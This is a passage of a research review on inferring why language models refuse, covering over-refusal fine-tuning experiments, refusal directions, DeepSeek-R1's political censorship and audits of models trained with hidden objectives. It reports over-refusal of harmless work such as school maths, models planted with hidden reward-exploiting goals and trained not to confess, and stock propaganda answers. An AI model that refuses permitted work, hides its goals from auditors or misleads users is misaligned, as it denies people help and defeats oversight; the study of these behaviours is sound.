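The researchers started with a version of Llama-3-8B that someone had fine-tuned to stop refusing. They trained it either on refusals alone or on refusals plus ordinary examples, with 80% of the weight on the ordinary ones. The table gives the percentage of harmless versions that the model refused.

| Harmless version of a training request | Before training | Refusals only | 80% weight on ordinary examples |
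|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the original | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Same content in other words | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
| One detail dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Several details dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

Refusals become less common only gradually as requests move away from the training data. Nearly half of the loosest versions of the training requests still drew a refusal, although they shared little more than a subject with the originals.

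Over-refusal can persist even when the training data include harmless look-alikes with helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer an explanation based on gradients, which show how each example would change the weights. For a harmless look-alike x, let

m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(answer | x)

so that a higher m means a stronger leaning towards refusal. Suppose the model takes one small training step on harmful requests paired with refusals. If ḡ is the average gradient of the loss on those examples and η is the step size, m changes by approximately

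η · ⟨g_refuse − g_answer, ḡ⟩

where g_refuse and g_answer are the gradients for refusing x and for answering it, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. The change is positive whenever ḡ is better aligned with g_refuse than with g_answer. In that case, every step on harmful examples pushes x towards refusal, and the helpful answer to x in the training data has to push it back.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues found that gradients from harmful examples mostly point the same way and add up, while gradients from the look-alikes vary more in direction and partly cancel out. The harmful gradients were also more similar to g_refuse than to g_answer. Meta had already safety-trained this model, so the pattern might be weaker in a base model. Lu and colleagues found something similar with a different measure in models without safety training. Harmful prompts and look-alikes affected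 each other strongly from the start, and ordinary fine-tuning barely changed that.

### Harmless contrast examples

The training data for Tulu 3 included contrast examples, which are harmless prompts that resemble ones a model should decline, paired with helpful answers. According to the paper *Tulu 3* (2024), about 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (12%) concerned safety or other requests that the model should decline. Nearly 11,000 of these came from CoCoNot, a dataset that includes contrast examples. The paper credits such examples with preventing over-refusal but gives no figure for their effect.

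Xue and colleagues trained the same Llama-3 model on harmful requests together with either about 22,000 harmless general examples from Alpaca or 248 harmless examples built from the refusal triggers. They tried both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. The table gives the percentage of requests refused, which they measured by searching for refusal phrases.

| Test set | Before training | Fine-tuning, Alpaca | Fine-tuning, matched | Reward, Alpaca | Reward, matched |
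|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (general requests) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SQL-1k (database queries) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 | 67.0 | 18.0 |
| OR-Bench-Hard (looks harmful) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 98.5 | 57.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful) | 14.3 | 98.6 | 92.1 | 91.8 | 74.7 |

The 248 matched examples did far more to limit over-refusal than the 22,000 general ones. Xue and colleagues write that their data reduced over-refusal to below its starting level, but the model refused more often in all five harmless sets after fine-tuning than before. The matched examples also led the model to refuse fewer harmful requests.

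The examples need to match the harmful data closely. When Xue and colleagues used versions that dropped one detail, the fine-tuned model refused 54.6% of the Koala requests, almost as many as with Alpaca. Contrast examples seem to work mainly on requests similar to them. If a closed model separates harmful and harmless requests well on one topic but poorly on a neighbouring one, its developer may have written contrast examples only for the first.

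The refusals of school maths are puzzling, because Bianchi and colleagues also used about 20,000 Alpaca examples and saw no loss of general ability. Weighting may explain part of the difference. Xue and colleagues weight the loss on harmful and harmless examples separately, so a few hundred refusals could count for as much as thousands of ordinary examples. The two teams also started from different models. An outsider therefore can't work out the number of safety examples from the rate of over-refusal, since 2,000 examples in one recipe can cause less over-refusal than a few hundred in another.

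### What the objective adds

The table also shows that two objectives can produce different refusals from the same data. With Alpaca as the harmless set, supervised fine-tuning made the model refuse 96% of maths problems, while with the rule-based reward it still answered all of them. Both made it refuse nearly every prompt in OR-Bench-Hard. One explanation is that supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of refusal text, and this increase can spread to any request. Under reinforcement learning, a model that hardly ever refuses maths problems produces few such refusals to reinforce, and the penalty for drift discourages changes that don't increase the reward.

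If this holds more widely, refusals spread across unrelated requests would point to supervised training on refusals, while refusals limited to harmful requests and ones that resemble them would fit training with a reward better. But the two runs may have differed only in strength, since the reward also produced fewer refusals of harmful requests. A commercial developer would also notice if its model refused arithmetic and fix the problem before release.

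In another test, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on replies that begin to comply and then refuse, a remedy for shallow safety alignment. With Alpaca, this version refused 51% of the maths problems and 99.9% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Training a model to refuse after it has begun to comply evidently doesn't prevent over-refusal.

Rewards can shape the style of a refusal as well as its frequency. In OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024), as von Recum and colleagues describe them, a model classifies simple propositions about a conversation as true or false, such as whether it contains threatening language. Rules specify which propositions should be true and which false, and the reward is based on how the classifications compare with them. A rule can require a brief apology and penalise any judgement of the user, which would produce refusals much like GPT-4o's. OpenAI published a simplified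 policy with four content categories but not the policy it uses for its products.

Anthropic's original constitutional training (2022) left more of the classification to the grading model. Von Recum and colleagues point out that its prompts used broad words such as "toxic" and "harmful" and relied on the model to determine what they covered. The resulting refusal boundary would partly reflect how the grading model applied those words, so an outsider could mistake a quirk of that model for a decision by the company.

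Developers can also train a model to reason over a written policy before it answers, as OpenAI did with deliberative alignment (2024). Such a model would probably draw the same distinctions as the policy and keep to them when the user rewords a request. The reasoning is usually hidden, so an outsider would have to look for this consistency in the replies. Consistency is only a weak sign of this method, because training on a large and varied set of example refusals might also produce it.

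Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, rewards a reply for being both safe and useful. Suppose the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, and a user asks for a reference from a landlord who doesn't exist. The scores in this table are invented.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Advice on explaining a missing rental history | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
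| The forged letter | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A reward that only checked whether the model had avoided the forgery would score the first two replies equally, so the model could learn to give the flat refusal. The product reward scores the advice higher. A model trained this way should refuse less and give more partial answers, so a map that records only refusals could wrongly suggest that its developer had relaxed the safety training. Partial answers can also have other causes, as in RefusalBench.

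### Refusals without safety training

Some refusals don't come from safety fine-tuning. The base Llama-3.1-8B that Chawla and colleagues tested had no fine-tuning, yet it refused some requests. Its refusal rate was only 6.5 percentage points higher on AdvBench's harmful prompts than on OR-Bench-Hard's harmless ones, which suggests that many of these refusals had little to do with harm. Phrase matching may also have counted some incoherent replies as refusals.

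Ordinary fine-tuning data can add more refusals. Von Recum and colleagues found 120 refusals in Alpaca, which many researchers treat as free of safety data. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on shared ChatGPT conversations inherit some of ChatGPT's caution. They also tested Guanaco, which was fine-tuned on conversations that volunteers wrote for the Open Assistant project. Guanaco gave unsafe replies to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 of 50 for LLaMA trained on Alpaca alone. Guanaco also had a different system prompt, which may explain some of the gap.

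Removing all the safety datasets from Tulu 3's supervised fine-tuning data lowered the 8B model's average score on six safety tests from 93.1 to 74.7. Two other models fine-tuned from Llama 3 bases scored only 43.5 and 47.8, so much of Tulu 3's remaining safety probably came from its other data. One possible source is WildChat, which contributed 100,000 prompts from real conversations with GPT-4. Removing only WildChat raised the score slightly, to 95.2, but the paper reports no test with both WildChat and the safety datasets removed.

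Refusals learned from another model can be hard to recognise. GPT-4o wrote new replies to the prompts from one of Tulu 3's largest safety datasets. The Tulu 3 team also deleted messages containing certain keywords, including "OpenAI", which would have removed the kind of phrase that revealed the source of Grok's refusals. Tulu 3's refusals could therefore resemble GPT-4o's without mentioning OpenAI.

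Later training can change refusals too. The 8B model's safety score fell from 93.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 87.2 after DPO, and then to 85.5 after reinforcement learning on mathematics and following precise instructions. That last stage had no safety objective. If a closed model refuses slightly less after an update, its developer may have changed only the maths training.

### How refusal reaches topics outside the data

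Experiments on models' internal activations suggest how refusal can spread to topics absent from the safety data. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction in the activations of each of 13 open chat models that controlled refusal. Strengthening it made the model refuse even harmless requests, such as one about the benefits of yoga.

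Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that this account is incomplete. They studied 11 kinds of refusal in three open models, including refusals of hate speech, professional advice, incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as a person. Each kind had its own direction. In Gemma-2-9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were almost unrelated. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals due to missing abilities or information formed another.

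Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. Some led it to cite a policy, while others led it to ask for missing context or to deflect. The researchers traced this pattern to a core set of internal features shared by many kinds of refusal, plus other features specific to a style or subject.

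Different kinds of refusal share only part of their mechanism. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals mostly disappeared, but the model still declined about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as a person. Training a model to refuse requests about fraud is therefore more likely to make it refuse requests about forgery than to make it refuse unanswerable questions.

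A shared core could spread refusal from one topic to others. If fine-tuning on fraud strengthened the core enough to multiply the odds of refusal tenfold on every topic, the refusal rate would rise from 10% to 53% on one topic but only from 0.1% to 1% on another. An outsider would find new refusals on the first topic and might assume that the developer had added data about it.

Artificially strengthening a direction isn't the same as training, so these results show only that such spread is plausible. The fine-tuning experiments are more direct evidence. After Xue and colleagues trained a model on refusals of harmful requests, it also refused school maths and database queries. Bianchi and colleagues found that more safety data also led to more refusals of physically dangerous advice, such as blocking a car's exhaust with a potato to reduce pollution. Their training requests came from a different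 source, but they didn't check it for similar advice. None of these researchers removed every example on one topic, trained on the rest, and measured refusals on the missing topic, which would be the cleanest test.

The findings about style suggest another clue to where a refusal came from. If the style of a refusal depends on features specific to a subject, a refusal that has spread to a new topic might keep the style of the original topic. For example, a model trained to refuse malware requests with a warning about the law might give the same warning when it declines a harmless question about network settings. Researchers could test this by training an open model to refuse two topics in clearly different styles and seeing which style appears on topics near each.

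### Tracing refusals to training examples

With full access to a model, researchers can estimate how individual training examples affect its refusals. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) did this for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*.

1. They broke the activations in one layer into thousands of features and kept the 75 that differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts.
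2. They fitted a linear model that predicts the log-probability of the opening "I can't" from those features. Its weights are W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where X holds the features for each prompt, Y the log-probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and λ keeps the weights from growing too large.
3. They took one training step on a single example, measured how X and Y changed, and calculated the resulting change in the weights, ΔW. The example's score is the dot product of ΔW and W, which is positive if the example reinforces the existing pattern.

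The 200 scored examples were 100 refusals of harmful requests from the data by Bianchi and colleagues and 100 helpful answers from Alpaca. Many examples affected several features, and some had their largest effect on a feature unrelated to their content. Retraining without those examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full set.

The linear model captures only part of how Llama refuses. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted 69.6% of outcomes correctly, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0%. Its lead over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, at 63.9% against 50%. The 200 examples were also not the ones Meta had used. The scores estimate how each example would affect the finished model, not which examples originally taught it to refuse.

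An outsider studying a closed model lacks almost everything this method requires: the weights, gradients, internal activations and training examples. At best, the service might return the log-probability of "I can't". The outsider could run the method on an open model instead, using examples the closed model's developer might plausibly have written. But Habibi and colleagues calculate each score from one model's own features and gradients, so an example that matters in the open model may have had little effect on the closed one.

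## Arguing from the refusal map to data and objectives

Suppose an outsider has a good refusal map of a closed model and has ruled out filters as the cause of the refusals. The model refuses 95% of requests to forge a landlord's reference, a payslip or a doctor's note, but answers questions about how such documents work. At least three training histories could have produced this map.

- The developer wrote example refusals of requests for forged documents and added harmless contrast examples.
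- The developer trained the model on a rule against deceiving third parties, using requests about phishing emails and fake charities. Refusal then spread to forged documents.
- The developer used an older model to write its ordinary instruction data. The older model refused to forge documents, and some of its refusals stayed in the data. Nobody at the company gave forged documents any thought.

| Training history | Did training make refusal more likely? | Did the data contain examples? | Did the developer intend it? |
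|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written rule | Yes | No | Yes, in general terms |
| Older model's replies | Yes | Yes | No |

Further tests can change how likely each of these histories seems. A payslip for use as a film prop deceives nobody, so a model trained on the rule should tend to write it, while a model trained on the written examples might refuse. But a model trained on the rule might also refuse if its grader was overcautious, so the result wouldn't be decisive. Rager and colleagues admit that their crawler "cannot identify the source of refusal behavior" without access to the data.

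### Why more queries don't settle it

Even a perfect map would leave the objective open. Rearranging the earlier formula for ideal penalised training gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Here π is the trained model, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities of all replies to a request x add up to one. An outsider who knew both models exactly would still not know β or Z(x). Adding the same amount to the reward for every reply to a request changes Z(x) but not the trained model. A developer who gives a refusal 1 point and a forged letter 0 ends up with the same model as one who gives them −9 and −10, so the outsider can't tell whether the training rewarded refusals or punished forgeries.

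A closed model's π₀ is usually unknown as well. The odds of refusal in the map are 19 to 1. If the starting model refused 5% of these requests, training multiplied the odds by 361, which requires a reward gap of 5.9β between refusing and complying. If the starting model refused half of them, a gap of 2.9β is enough. If it already refused 95%, perhaps because its pretraining text included many chatbot transcripts, training need not have favoured refusal at all.

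### Five grades of claim

Claims about refusals differ in how much evidence they need. It helps to grade each one by what it asserts.

| Grade | What the claim asserts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Service | The service refuses X | Repeated requests under recorded conditions |
| Model | The model itself refuses X | Evidence against filters, fallback models and system prompts, or the same weights run elsewhere |
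| Training | Training after pretraining made the model more likely to refuse X | The starting model, or a close relative, for comparison |
| Data | The training data contained examples of X | The data, a disclosure, or a trace that is hard to explain otherwise |
| Intent | The developer meant the model to refuse X | A published rule, a statement or internal documents |

A claim of a higher grade can be true when one of a lower grade is false. If a developer intends a refusal but builds it into a filter, the intent claim is true and the model claim is false. Training data can also contain refusals of X that the model never learned. But evidence for one grade is often reported as evidence for another. For example, the scripting exception in RefusalBench supports a service claim, but calling it a deliberate policy makes an intent claim.

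### A Bayesian example with invented figures

Suppose a model refuses nearly every request in one category. The outsider wants to know whether the training data contained examples of that category or whether refusal spread from other topics. All the figures here are invented. The outsider starts with even odds and assumes that a refusal rate this high has a probability of 0.9 if the category was in the data and 0.6 if refusal merely spread. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

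1 · (0.9/0.6) = 1.5, or a probability of 60%

The high rate therefore says little, because spread could easily have produced it too. Now suppose the outsider sets the rate aside and considers a different observation. The model uses one fixed sentence to refuse requests in this category and never uses it elsewhere. If that has a probability of 0.5 when the category was in the data and 0.05 when refusal spread, the odds become

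1 · (0.5/0.05) = 10, or a probability of 91%

It is tempting to multiply the two ratios, which gives odds of 15 to 1 and a probability of 94%. This is valid only if the two observations are independent under each hypothesis, so that once we assume a hypothesis, knowing the refusal rate doesn't change the probability of the fixed sentence. In general, the joint probability is

P(rate and sentence | H) = P(rate | H) · P(sentence | rate, H)

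and the last factor is not the same as P(sentence | H) when the observations depend on each other. They probably do here, because a model that rarely refuses in a category gives the outsider few chances to notice a fixed sentence. In the extreme case, the sentence appears only when the refusal rate is high. Observing both then has the same probability as observing the sentence alone, 0.5 or 0.05, and the answer stays at 91%.

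The result also depends on the starting probability. If the outsider thinks only one in ten such categories was in the data, the fixed sentence raises the probability to 53%. If the sentence could easily have come from another model's output on that topic, without the developer choosing the topic, it is weaker evidence of what the developer intended than of what the data contained. Researchers could replace the invented figures with measured ones by training an open model with one topic left out of its safety data.

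### DeepSeek-R1's political refusals

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1, so researchers can check claims about it that they could not check for a closed model. They have to distinguish the full-size R1 from the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, including the DeepSeek-R1-70B that Rager and colleagues studied.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes sending 646 politically sensitive topics in Chinese to R1 through DeepSeek's API. For some of them, the API returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. These errors show that the service refuses some political requests, but they don't show how DeepSeek trained R1.

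The evidence about the model itself comes mainly from *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), which reports that R1 also avoids Chinese political topics when people run the weights on their own machines, where DeepSeek's filters don't apply. The researchers first had to separate this behaviour from ordinary caution about harm. An existing set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party was a poor test because many asked for something harmful, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of them. The researchers therefore collected new prompts, discarded any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept about 10,030 that R1 censored.

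Only 2.7% of R1's replies to these prompts were outright refusals. The other 97.3% were stock answers that praised China or repeated its government's position, without any reasoning first. A map that recorded only refusals would have missed almost all of this behaviour.

Several findings suggest deliberate tuning. The researchers wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive categories, and R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of the questions in another 20. It usually refused with a fixed sentence about being an AI assistant designed to give "helpful and harmless responses". The missing reasoning also suggests training on finished answers, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-70B.

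DeepSeek built its general-purpose model V3 from the same pretrained base as R1, but V3 censored only 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts, so pretraining alone can't easily explain R1's behaviour. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers had selected prompts that R1 censored, guaranteeing it a score of 100%, and they ran V3 through Microsoft's Azure service. But R1 censored nearly as large a share of the fresh questions, which nobody had selected this way, so selection probably explains little of the gap.

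The claim about R1's training is therefore well supported, and the claim about its data is probably true. DeepSeek probably also intended these answers, since it is hard to see how a developer could produce such consistent official answers by accident. The evidence doesn't show whether DeepSeek wrote the answers, took them from another system or rewarded the model for producing them.

Distillation makes the smaller models much harder to judge. DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, and Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama version had the lowest rate, about 15 of 10,030 prompts, yet Rager and colleagues found that what appears to be the same model refused a wide range of Chinese political topics.

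The two studies used different prompts. Naseh and colleagues took most of theirs from Reddit and Twitter, while the crawler tested short requests that the model itself had generated. The teams' software may also have formatted the conversation or stored the weights differently, which can matter a great deal, as the rounding of Perplexity's version showed. Neither study tests these explanations, and until somebody does, even the model claim about DeepSeek-R1-70B holds only under particular conditions.

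If the 70-billion-parameter model does refuse such topics, DeepSeek may have included the refusals on purpose, or R1's own censored replies may have ended up in the 800,000 samples by accident. Naseh and colleagues showed that a few examples can be enough by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B on 1,000 reasoning samples plus a handful of censored answers about Taiwan.

| Censored examples added | Censored replies to 200 new questions about Taiwan |
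|---|---|
| 10 stock answers, chosen at random | 82.0% |
| 10 stock answers, chosen for variety | 84.5% |
| 10 copies of a fixed refusal, on different questions | 98.5% |
| 30 stock answers, chosen at random | 95.5% |

Censorship also spread to other Chinese political topics, while scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a developer watching only those scores might not notice. However, the 30 examples made up about 3% of the training set, and the same share of 800,000 samples would be more than 23,000. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of examples or their share matters more. An accident is therefore plausible for the smaller model but not for R1, and because both models use the same refusal sentence, it can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

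### A claim built on one conversation

Researchers may also draw conclusions from selective refusal with much less evidence. In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) analysed one 86-turn conversation in Korean with a commercial model, called Model-Z in the paper. Model-Z readily assessed other companies, for example by analysing the prospects of recruitment startups in Korea. When Lee asked it to judge its own provider, it said that it lacked internal documents or that the function wasn't available. Lee infers that this avoidance was policy-based and calls the pattern "learned incapacity".

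Lee considers three other explanations. A keyword filter would not easily explain why paraphrased questions drew the same response. A real lack of information would not explain why the model speculated freely about other companies without having their internal documents. Caution about legal liability fits better, and Lee accepts that it is compatible with learned incapacity. Lee also acknowledges that the study can't attribute the pattern to particular policies, training data, reward objectives or safeguards.

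The evidence supports a service claim about that conversation and little more. Lee chose the conversation because it showed the pattern, and was both its user and its coder. Each refusal became part of the input for later turns, which makes further refusals more likely. The tasks weren't closely matched, since forecasting a startup's chances is different from deciding whether a company manipulates its customers. Lee also relies on the model's agreement that its behaviour was inconsistent, but chatbots often agree with a persistent user, and a model has no special access to its training history.

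The paper's mathematical model adds no independent support. It estimates a hidden gap between "alignment pressure" and "competence" at each turn, so it has at least one adjustable value for every label it is meant to explain. Lee chose the amount of smoothing so that the turns in which Model-Z described itself would have a predicted probability of about 0.5. Lee interprets these values as a sign that Model-Z was in transition between states, although the choice of smoothing produced them. Lee does say that this choice was interpretive and that the mathematical model has no tested predictive value.

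Matched prompts would be a better test. A researcher could ask several providers' models the same question about each provider, always in a new conversation. If Model-Z judged every company except its own provider, while the other models did judge that provider, the selective pattern would be well established. It could still come from a system prompt, so the researcher would have to rule that out before making any claim about training.

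### Testing auditors on hidden behaviours

Researchers can test black-box inference by training a model to behave in some hidden way and asking auditors to identify the behavior. Marks and colleagues ran such an auditing game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in its reward. Three of four teams found the objective. The fourth, which had only API access and no weights or training data, failed. Because only one team worked under these limits, its failure could be due to limited access or to the team's skill or luck, but it is still a reason for caution when inferring objectives from replies alone.

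A larger test followed in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which used 56 models, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. An auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. Three tools that use another model to generate many varied prompts raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, more than any tool that examined the audited model's activations.

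These results may overstate what outsiders can do, because the three best tools need controls that most closed services don't offer. One uses prefilling, one makes the model write the user's next message, and one removes the chat format. An outsider with an ordinary chat API is closer to the 35.5% condition, though a stronger auditing agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better.

Refusals may be easier to find than most hidden behaviours. One of the 14 behaviours was a strong concern for animal welfare, which led the model to withhold information from users who might harm animals. The agent found this behaviour in 60 of 64 audits through conversation alone, but found a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 audits of one model. A political slant in longer answers is harder to notice than the absence of information the user asked for.

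Sheshadri and colleagues also found that success depended on how they trained the models. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confession. The rate was 22.2% on models that learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. Refusal training often uses example conversations, so results from the easier models may overstate what an outsider can achieve.

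Even a successful audit identifies a model's behaviour but not the training data that produced it. One tool came closer to revealing the data by making models write the user's side of a conversation. Models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. These invented users resembled the ones in the training data and led the auditing agent to the hidden behaviour.

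*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases on clinical tasks and measures how often each model openly used its bias in its written reasoning. Models that did so more often were much easier to audit from the outside (ρ = 0.79). Many closed reasoning models hide or summarise their reasoning, so an outsider may lack the evidence that made these audits succeed.

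### Recovering a reward from a trained model

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward that would explain observed behaviour, so in principle it could recover the objective of safety fine-tuning. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested it on two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters). They trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a known toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to reconstruct that reward.

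The method compares a non-toxic reply y⁺ from the trained model with a toxic reply y⁻ from the starting model. It fits a reward R̂ to score y⁺ above y⁻, with a larger penalty when the order is wrong. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Training a new model with the smaller model's recovered reward reduced the share of toxic outputs from 12.4% to 6.2%, about as much as training with the original reward.

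The test was easier than an outsider's task because the researchers already knew that toxicity was the relevant property and chose their pairs accordingly. An outsider who guessed the wrong property might recover a convincing reward for something the developer never trained. The larger model is also a weak test, since the original training reduced its toxic outputs only from about 24% to 22%. A recovered reward could classify toxicity well without revealing much about that training.

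The researchers also saved 60 versions of the reward during one run. Eight of them classified text about equally well but scored it differently. Some gave large rewards to non-toxic text, and others heavily penalised toxic text. This variety is a problem for someone trying to identify what a developer actually rewarded, though Joselowitz and colleagues see it as useful because each version might reflect a different human preference.

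*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. The researchers assume the reward is a weighted sum of features of the reply, R(y) = θᵀφ(y), where φ(y) lists the features and θ their weights. As in an ordinary reward model, the probability that a reply from the trained model beats one from the starting model depends on the difference between their rewards. The researchers use Bayes' rule to infer a distribution over θ from many such pairs of replies. They add the pairs in rounds and check whether the distribution narrows. They also look for requests on which the plausible rewards disagree, which shows an auditor where not to trust the result.

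A narrow distribution means only that few rewards of the assumed kind fit the pairs. More pairs will usually narrow it even if the true reward depends on something missing from φ. For this reason, Bou and colleagues also train a new model on the inferred reward and compare it with one trained on the true reward. This is a good laboratory test, but an outsider can't make the comparison without the true reward.

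Newer methods haven't removed the ambiguity. *Learning from Failures* (2025) gives extra weight to cases that earlier versions of the method handled badly, to narrow the range of plausible rewards. *IR³* (2026) trains a network to pick out the trained model's reply from among the starting model's replies, but acknowledges that several rewards can still lead to the same behaviour.

All of these methods compare the trained model with an earlier one, which a closed service rarely offers. An outsider could instead compare two released versions of a closed model. The comparison would at best recover the net change between them, and could mislead if the developer trained the newer version from a different starting point.

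### What outsiders have established without inside access

These limits support the broader argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) that auditors who can only send requests and read replies can't study a system's parts, including its filters, separately. The paper also argues that the auditors' choice of prompts biases the results. Tracing a problem to a dataset or a developer's decision requires access to training data, documentation, code and the developer's own test results, which the paper calls "outside-the-box" access.

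RefusalBench illustrates the problem with filters, since its published results do not state how many of the refusals Claude itself wrote. Outsiders can sometimes distinguish a model's refusals from a filter's, as Jordan did with stop reasons and error codes, but he relied on information that the developers chose to return and could stop returning. Fable 5's hidden safeguard left no such trace, so it fits the argument of Casper and colleagues better than Jordan's case does.

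Outsiders have also found problems that a developer had missed, such as the political refusals in the quantized version of Perplexity's model. That case supports *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit because such access provides concrete evidence about the system. But Rager and colleagues, who found the refusals, also had both versions of the weights and help from a Perplexity engineer. With the API alone, they would have known that the service refused but not why.

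Black-box access is therefore enough for most service claims and, with good metadata, for many model claims. Casper and colleagues are right about data and intent claims, for which outsiders usually need the developer's help. A developer could settle a data claim directly, without publishing everything, by letting an auditor search the safety data for one topic and report how many records matched.

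### Comparing refusals with published rules

An outsider can also compare a refusal map with OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution or the test results in system cards. This comparison is most useful for inferring intent, because a published rule shows what the developer wanted even if training failed to achieve it.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison for 16 models from six developers. The researchers split OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's published rules into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each. Language models then judged whether each reply followed the relevant statement. When each company's own models were the judges, Anthropic's models followed their company's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Google's document was a set of rules from 2022 for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot, so Google's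 lower score may reflect a poor choice of document. The researchers selected prompts to draw a range of good and bad replies, so these figures don't measure how often the models follow the rules in ordinary use.

The Model Spec recommends refusing in a single sentence, with a brief apology and a brief statement of inability, and says that refusals should never be preachy. GPT-4.1's refusals fit this description well, while those of most models from other developers fit it poorly. Claude's refusals were often long and included comments that the judges considered judgmental.

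OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.1 on this rule, but the match doesn't prove it. Raters or example refusals could have produced the style, as with GPT-4o, and so could a system prompt. OpenAI could also have written the rule to describe a habit its models already had. Llama 3.1's bare refusals come close to the same style, although Meta had no obvious reason to train on OpenAI's rules.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed and colleagues report that, overall, Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's Model Spec better than OpenAI's own models did. Anthropic presumably didn't train Claude on the Model Spec, so a model can follow a document closely without having been trained on it. Many of the rules describe behaviour that almost any developer would want, such as avoiding extremist content, so models with different training histories are about equally likely to follow them.

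A match is better evidence when the rule is unusual, has recently changed or makes a fine distinction, such as the line between adult advice and erotica in GPT-4o's refusals. An outsider could also compare versions of a model from before and after a rule changed. If the behaviour changed at the same point, and competitors' models did not change in the same way, it would be reasonable to think that the new rule influenced the training.

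A mismatch between a model's behaviour and a published rule needs equally careful interpretation. Most models scored badly on a Model Spec statement about preventing imminent harm because the judges marked them down for explaining how to perform CPR. The statement recommends disclaimers and only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues blame the statement's wording, since explaining CPR might prevent harm. Rules can also go out of date. GPT-5.3 seldom apologises and often passes moral judgement, which conflicts with the refusal style in *SpecEval*, but OpenAI may have changed the rule before it trained that model.

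### How to report a claim

A published claim about refusals should include its grade, the rival explanations that the evidence rules out (or a note that it rules out none), and the date and access path of the evidence. Evidence from another date or access path needs a new entry, because the service may have changed even if the model's name has not. The table applies this template to four claims.

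| Claim | Grade | Rivals excluded | Date | Access path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 gives stock answers or refuses on Chinese politics | Model | DeepSeek's filters; ordinary caution about harm | By May 2025 | Downloadable weights |
| Training after pretraining made R1 more likely to do this | Training | Pretraining alone, by comparison with V3 | By May 2025 | R1's weights; V3 through Azure |
| Perplexity's R1-1776-70B refused Chinese political topics after rounding | Model | Retraining, since the unrounded weights answered | Before April 8, 2025 | Perplexity's API; both versions of the weights |
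| Model-Z declined to judge its provider | Service | General inability to analyse companies | December 2025 | Public interface; one 86-turn conversation in Korean |
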